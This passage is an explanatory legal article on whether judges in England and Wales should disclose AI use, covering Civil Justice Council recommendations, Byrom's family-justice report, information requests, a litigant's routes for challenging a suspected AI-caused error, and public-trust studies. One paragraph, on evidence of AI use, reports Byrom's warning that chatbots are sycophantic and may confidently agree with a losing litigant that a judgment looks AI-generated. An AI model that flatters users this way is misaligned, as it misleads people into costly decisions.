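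Lawyers would not have to declare AI use in statements of case, which set out each side's claims, or in skeleton arguments, as long as a named lawyer took professional responsibility for the document. The Council wants the committee that writes the civil procedure rules to draft a practice direction on its recommendations, which do not yet bind anyone. At least one judge has already taken a similar step, instructing expert witnesses in November to be open about their AI use, according to So (2026), in *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use*.

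The report does not settle what judges should disclose. The Civil Justice Council set up the working group in January 2025 to decide whether rules were needed for legal representatives, so its remit did not cover judges' tools. It also excluded litigants without lawyers, but so many people asked for guidance on them that the group recommended urgent work on the subject.

The Council's reasoning can support arguments both for and against requiring judges to declare AI use. A judgment resembles a skeleton argument in that a named professional takes responsibility for it and readers can check its reasoning, which suggests that a judge need not declare AI use. But the other side can answer a skeleton argument, which it cannot do with an AI summary it has never seen. If the summary includes an interpretation of what a witness meant, it is also close to an expert's work, and the Council thinks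 the parties should be able to test an expert's methods.

If the Council's recommendations take effect, a tenant giving evidence about a leaking pipe will have to declare that AI did not shape her account, but the judge could read an AI summary of it without telling her.

### Byrom's report on the family courts

Natalie Byrom criticises this secrecy most directly in her report for the Nuffield Family Justice Observatory, *Delegated by default? Privately owned technology in the family justice system*. She found little public information about judges' Copilot, and describes the protections around private technology in family justice as a "patchwork". According to Hilborne, she considers them "wholly inadequate to protect litigants or the justice system".

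Byrom also warns that AI can subtly change the meaning of evidence in domestic abuse cases. For example, a woman might write, "He checked my phone every night and I stopped seeing my friends." An AI summary might read, "The couple argued about her phone and she saw less of her friends." The summary presents a pattern of control as a quarrel between equals, though neither half of it is obviously invented. English law treats controlling or coercive behaviour as a form of domestic abuse, so the change could affect whether the court finds that abuse took place and, in turn, where the children live.

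The mother would probably notice the change at once, but the judge might miss it, particularly after reading several similar statements that day. This is a good reason to let parties in such cases see AI summaries of their evidence. Sharing them would take some care, since a father who received a summary of the mother's statement might use it to reopen arguments about her account.

According to ExChange Wales' *Delegated By Default?*, Byrom's recommendations cover governance, transparency and consumer protection. The consumer protection is mainly for people who take legal advice from chatbots. Byrom found that there is "currently no redress" for them if the advice is bad.

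The closest thing to an official answer predates the report. In December 2025, Levitt answered a question about transparency, as well as independence and accuracy, by referring to the judiciary's own guidance. That guidance does not generally require judges to disclose their use of AI, so it does not help a parent who wants to know whether a judge used it.

### Published records and information requests

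Central government departments must publish a record under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard for tools that deal directly with the public or significantly influence decisions about people. The record includes the tool's purpose, who is responsible for it, what data it uses and how people review its output.

A tool from HMCTS or the Ministry of Justice can therefore need a record, even though the judiciary is not a government department. In practice, parties have learned little about judges' tools from these records. Judicial Transcribe was in use before the ministry published a record for it, and Sargeant, who searched the register, lists no separate entry for judges' Copilot.

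The ministry could publish a record for Copilot voluntarily. An official could argue that none is needed because Copilot only helps judges write and search, but that argument is less convincing when a judge relies on Copilot's summary to decide whether to believe an asylum seeker.

A party can also ask for documents under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, which covers the ministry, including HMCTS, but not judges. The party might obtain the contract for a tool, its data protection impact assessment or the results of a pilot, although the ministry could withhold parts for reasons such as security or commercial confidentiality. The party will not usually obtain a judge's prompts, because section 32 exempts documents that a court creates for particular proceedings. Nor can a party get them through data protection law, because judicial work is exempt from the right to a copy of one's data.

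These sources can help a party understand a tool, but they do not show whether the judge used it in that party's case. The party has to ask the judge, who may decline to answer. Under *Warren v Warren* (1997), nobody can compel a judge to give evidence about how he or she performed the judicial role.

### What a litigant can do about a suspected error

Suppose a homeowner sues a builder over a leaking roof. On 3 May she had emailed him, "I accept that you've finished, but it still leaks." The judgment records that she "accepted the work on 3 May", and she loses. She suspects that an AI summary left out the second half of her sentence.

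She has four possible routes.

| Route | What she has to show | Whether proof of AI use matters | What she can gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ask the judge for a correction | The email and the passage that misstates it | No | A corrected or reconsidered judgment |
| Appeal | An error that makes the decision wrong, or a serious irregularity that makes it unjust | Occasionally | A new decision or a new hearing |
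| Fair-trial argument | That the judge did not properly examine her case, or relied on material she could not answer | Often | Usually the same as an appeal |
| Conduct complaint | Misconduct by the judge | Yes, if the complaint is about the AI use itself | Discipline for the judge, but no change to the result |

**Correction** is the quickest and cheapest route. Judges in the civil courts often send lawyers a confidential draft before handing down a judgment, so her solicitor may be able to point out the problem then. Afterwards, rule 40.12 of the Civil Procedure Rules allows the court to correct an "accidental slip or omission" at any time. That would cover a wrong date but not her complaint, because she wants the judge to change a finding.

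A judge can change a finding until the court makes the order formal by sealing it. The Supreme Court confirmed this in *Re L and B* (2013), where a family judge had changed her mind about which parent injured a child. Judges are reluctant to reopen a decision because the winning side is entitled to rely on it, so the homeowner should write immediately and attach the email. She should not begin by accusing the judge of using AI, because she does not need to explain how the sentence got there if she can show that it is wrong.

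If the reasons are unclear rather than wrong, the homeowner can ask the judge to expand them. The Court of Appeal encouraged this in *English v Emery Reimbold & Strick* (2002), partly to avoid unnecessary appeals. She might ask why the judge thought she had accepted a roof she described as leaking.

**Appeal.** In a civil case she normally has 21 days to seek permission to appeal, and must show that the appeal has a real prospect of success or that there is some other compelling reason to hear it. The misread email is good evidence because anyone can compare it with the judgment. She also has to show that the misreading affected the decision, so the appeal would probably fail if the judge had a separate, convincing reason for finding that a storm caused the leak.

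Most appeals from tribunals are limited to errors of law. Under *E v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2004), a factual mistake can count as an error of law if the true fact is uncontentious and objectively verifiable, the appellant was not responsible for the mistake, and it played a material part in the reasoning. Misquoting a document might meet this test. Criminal appeals have their own rules.

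An omission is much harder to appeal. A judgment might describe the email accurately but never mention a roofer's report that supports the homeowner. In *Volpi v Volpi* (2022), Lord Justice Lewison explained that an appeal court must assume that the trial judge considered all the evidence unless there is a compelling reason to think otherwise. The judge's failure to mention the report therefore does not prove that the judge overlooked it.

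Non-disclosure hurts her most here. If she knew that the judge had worked from an AI summary that left out the roofer's report, she would have some evidence against the assumption, rather than only the judge's silence. The other side could still reply that the guidance requires judges to read the papers and that this judge presumably did.

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights gives a party the right to a fair hearing before an independent and impartial tribunal. Under the Human Rights Act 1998, a party would normally raise a complaint about a judge's decision through an appeal or judicial review, so an Article 6 argument is usually an extra ground rather than a separate case.

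In *Kraska v Switzerland* (1993), a Swiss judge had remarked in open court that he had not had time to read the whole file. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that a tribunal must properly examine the parties' submissions and evidence, but a majority found no violation because nothing else suggested that the judges had failed to examine the case carefully. An English litigant will seldom have evidence as strong as that remark. Proof that a judge used an AI summary would probably not be enough, but the argument would be much stronger if the litigant could show that the judge relied on the summary instead of the file.

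She would also have an argument if the judge relied on facts a tool had brought in from outside the case, although the ban on web access makes this less likely. The position statement requires AI use to protect fairness and impartiality, according to Scottish Legal News. She could cite that as the judiciary's own standard, but a breach alone would not win the appeal.

**Conduct complaints** about court judges go to the Judicial Conduct Investigations Office and must normally be made within three months of the event. The office will not reconsider a judge's decision, so it would reject a complaint that the judge misread the email. Complaints about tribunal judges and magistrates go elsewhere, under similar limits.

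A complaint is more likely to succeed if it concerns the judge's behaviour, for example pasting a confidential medical report into a public chatbot. The complainant would need evidence, such as a remark in court or a staff member's account. The judge could face anything from formal advice to removal from office, but the complainant would also have to appeal to change the judgment.

The steering group's route for escalating concerns might be a fifth option, and the best one for faults that affect many cases, but it is unclear from the press reports whether litigants may use it.

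### Evidence that a judge used AI

Software meant to detect AI writing is poor evidence of whether a judge used AI. It can flag formal human prose, which is common in judgments, as machine-written. It also cannot show whether a judge who wrote every word had first read a misleading AI summary.

Asking a chatbot whether the judge used AI is a worse way to find out. Hilborne reports Byrom's warning that these tools are prone to sycophancy, meaning they tend to agree with users even when the users are wrong. If a losing litigant pastes in a judgment and asks whether it looks AI-generated, the chatbot may say yes confidently and at length. An appeal based on that answer would waste the litigant's money.

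Invented authorities and quotations are better evidence of AI use, because a reader can check them against a source. In July 2025 two American federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings after lawyers pointed out serious errors. Three months later, in replies to questions from Senator Charles Grassley, both acknowledged that their staff had used AI. An intern had used ChatGPT in one case and a law clerk Perplexity in the other.

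The lawyers got the rulings withdrawn without proving that AI was involved. But the public learned the cause only because a senator asked, and a court that doesn't know the cause cannot easily prevent the same mistake elsewhere. A litigant in England who finds an invented quotation should therefore ask for a correction first, and separately ask how the error happened.

### Whether people see AI-assisted decisions as fair

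Judges may worry that disclosing their use of AI would damage confidence in their decisions. *Briefing paper spotlights AI benefits and risks in family justice system*, in Today's Family Lawyer, covers a Nuffield Family Justice Observatory paper that draws on a UK survey in which people worried about errors, over-reliance and a lack of transparency in AI decisions. But a general survey cannot show how a litigant would react to a judge who used AI for a summary and then wrote the decision personally.

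In *"It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage"*, Binns and colleagues (2018) ran three experiments in which people read descriptions of automated decisions about matters such as loans and insurance, with different styles of explanation. The style made a clear difference mainly when the same person could compare several styles. Some participants objected to a computer judging an individual by statistics about other people. The researchers concluded that there may be no single best way to explain such decisions. This is a reason not to expect too much from a standard sentence about AI in a judgment.

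*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, reports two American experiments in which people considered proceedings before a human judge fairer than those before an AI judge. The gap narrowed when the AI judge held a hearing or gave a decision that was easier to interpret. The gap seemed to depend more on whether people expected an accurate and thorough decision than on a belief that only a human could respect their dignity. This gives some support to Vos's view that the public may come to accept machine decisions, and less to Sumption's.

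Neither study tested the arrangement in England and Wales, where a human decides and AI assists. People might object much less to this, or they might object to learning about it afterwards. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI rollout in UK justice system is outpacing scrutiny, new report warns* describes limited evidence that AI improves people's experience of justice.

Researchers could test fairly cheaply how disclosing AI use affects trust in a judgment. They could give volunteers the same judgment in three versions: one that does not mention AI, one that explains how the judge used and checked it, and one that does not mention it but is followed by a news report revealing its use. If the third version damaged trust most, judges would have a practical reason to tell the parties before they found out another way. Some volunteers should be asked to imagine losing the case, because winners rarely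 complain about how a judge prepared.
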